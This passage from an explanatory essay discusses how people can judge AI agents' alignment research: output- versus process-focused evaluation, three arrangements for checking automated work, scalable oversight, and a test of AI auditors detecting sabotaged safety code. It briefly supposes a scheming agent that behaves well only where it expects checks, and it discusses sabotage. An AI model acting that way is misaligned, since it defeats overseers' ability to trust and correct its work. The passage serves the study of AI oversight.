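Carlsmith's distinction between output-focused and process-focused evaluation explains much of this disagreement. A reader who wants to know whether a string theory textbook written by professors is accurate can examine the book itself, which is output-focused, or ask who wrote it and how, which is process-focused. Most real judgements mix the two.

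People judging research rely on how it was produced, perhaps more than they notice. A researcher who reads a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get the right answer. There is less reason to assume this of an AI agent, so the paper itself has to provide more of the evidence. People who are good at judging one another's alignment research may therefore be worse at judging an AI agent's.

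Researchers can also study the process behind an AI agent's work by testing how its behaviour carries over from tasks they can check to tasks they can't, and by using interpretability to look for signs of how it reached an answer. This approach resembles Durán and Formanek's reliabilism, and both are weakest on unfamiliar tasks. A scheming agent could deliberately behave well wherever it expected people to check.

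Carlsmith is nevertheless fairly hopeful, partly because his first goal is more modest than Wentworth's. He wants AI research as good as that of the best human experts, which people can judge more easily than research far beyond their own. He also expects companies to work hard on evaluation, since they need to judge AI work in biology and business too. But that incentive is weaker for alignment. A company can eventually see from its revenue whether a business plan worked, but a hidden flaw in a model might not show up in any figure it tracks.

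### How much people still have to check

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the argument about undetected errors with Bowkis, had earlier considered with other colleagues how far people can hand over alignment research while still checking it. In *Automation collapse* they describe three arrangements:

- People write the alignment method, and AI fills in details that cannot make it unsafe.
- AI devises the method, and people check only the results of experiments on the models it produces.
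- AI devises the method, and people also check the reasoning behind it.

The AAR studies came closest to the second, which is attractive because people don't have to understand the AI's ideas. But Irving and colleagues argue that it doesn't avoid the usual problems. People who judge a method only by its results need a good reason to think the tests would catch an unsafe one. That reason has to cover the whole arrangement, including the AI agent, its tools and the tests. Because people designed that arrangement, it is in effect an alignment method written by people, and it needs the same scrutiny as any other.

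Irving and colleagues don't regard this as a reason to avoid automation, which could still make research much faster. They recommend writing down the argument for safety before the work starts, then asking whether a simpler system would do. For example, people could train one model to look for situations in which another behaves badly, instead of letting a research agent invent its own experiments. The simpler system would be easier to analyse and contain, and it could use weaker models that are less likely to cause trouble.

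The third arrangement gives people more information but also more work. Suppose an AI agent reports finding a prompt that makes a model misbehave. The agent may have found it by trying thousands of rewordings of a harmless request, and users might never write anything like it. To decide whether the prompt is evidence of misaligned goals, people have to understand how the agent found it and how realistic it is.

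### Starting with work that people can test

One reply to Bowkis and colleagues is to begin where mistakes are easiest to see. The August AAR study did this by choosing ten failures that already had benchmarks. Carlsmith proposes that AI agents then do a great deal of testable research, including on better ways to judge AI work, before people rely on them for conceptual questions. This would postpone the hardest judgements and might make them easier, but it would not remove them. Carlsmith acknowledges that combining varied evidence into an accurate estimate of risk is partly conceptual work.

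Developers could also keep each new generation of agents only slightly more capable than the last. Tests that worked on one generation would then be more likely to work on the next, and the older agents would be better able to study the newer ones. But small risks add up over many generations. If each assessment had a 1 per cent chance of missing a serious flaw, independently of the others, the chance of at least one miss in 20 generations would be about 18 per cent. A small overall gain in capability can also bring a sudden change in one important ability, as peralice's comparison of Fable 5.1 and 5.2 suggests.

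AI systems can help people to judge, for example by splitting a difficult question into easier ones or by debating each other in front of a human judge. Researchers call this scalable oversight. Bowkis and colleagues think these methods could be useful, but see two problems. Some of the smaller questions, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, will still need judgement. Someone must also combine the answers, and existing methods have no good way to do this when the answers are uncertain and may be wrong for the same reason.

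So far, AI has had limited success at catching planted errors. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a research digest, describes a test on 11 sabotaged sets of AI safety research code. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best AI auditor scored 0.77 at telling sabotaged code from sound code, and people with AI help scored slightly lower.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that could show whether such help is improving. In one, non-experts would use the help to judge work that experts can already grade reliably. In another, AI agents would work on research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, so only the researchers would know the answers.
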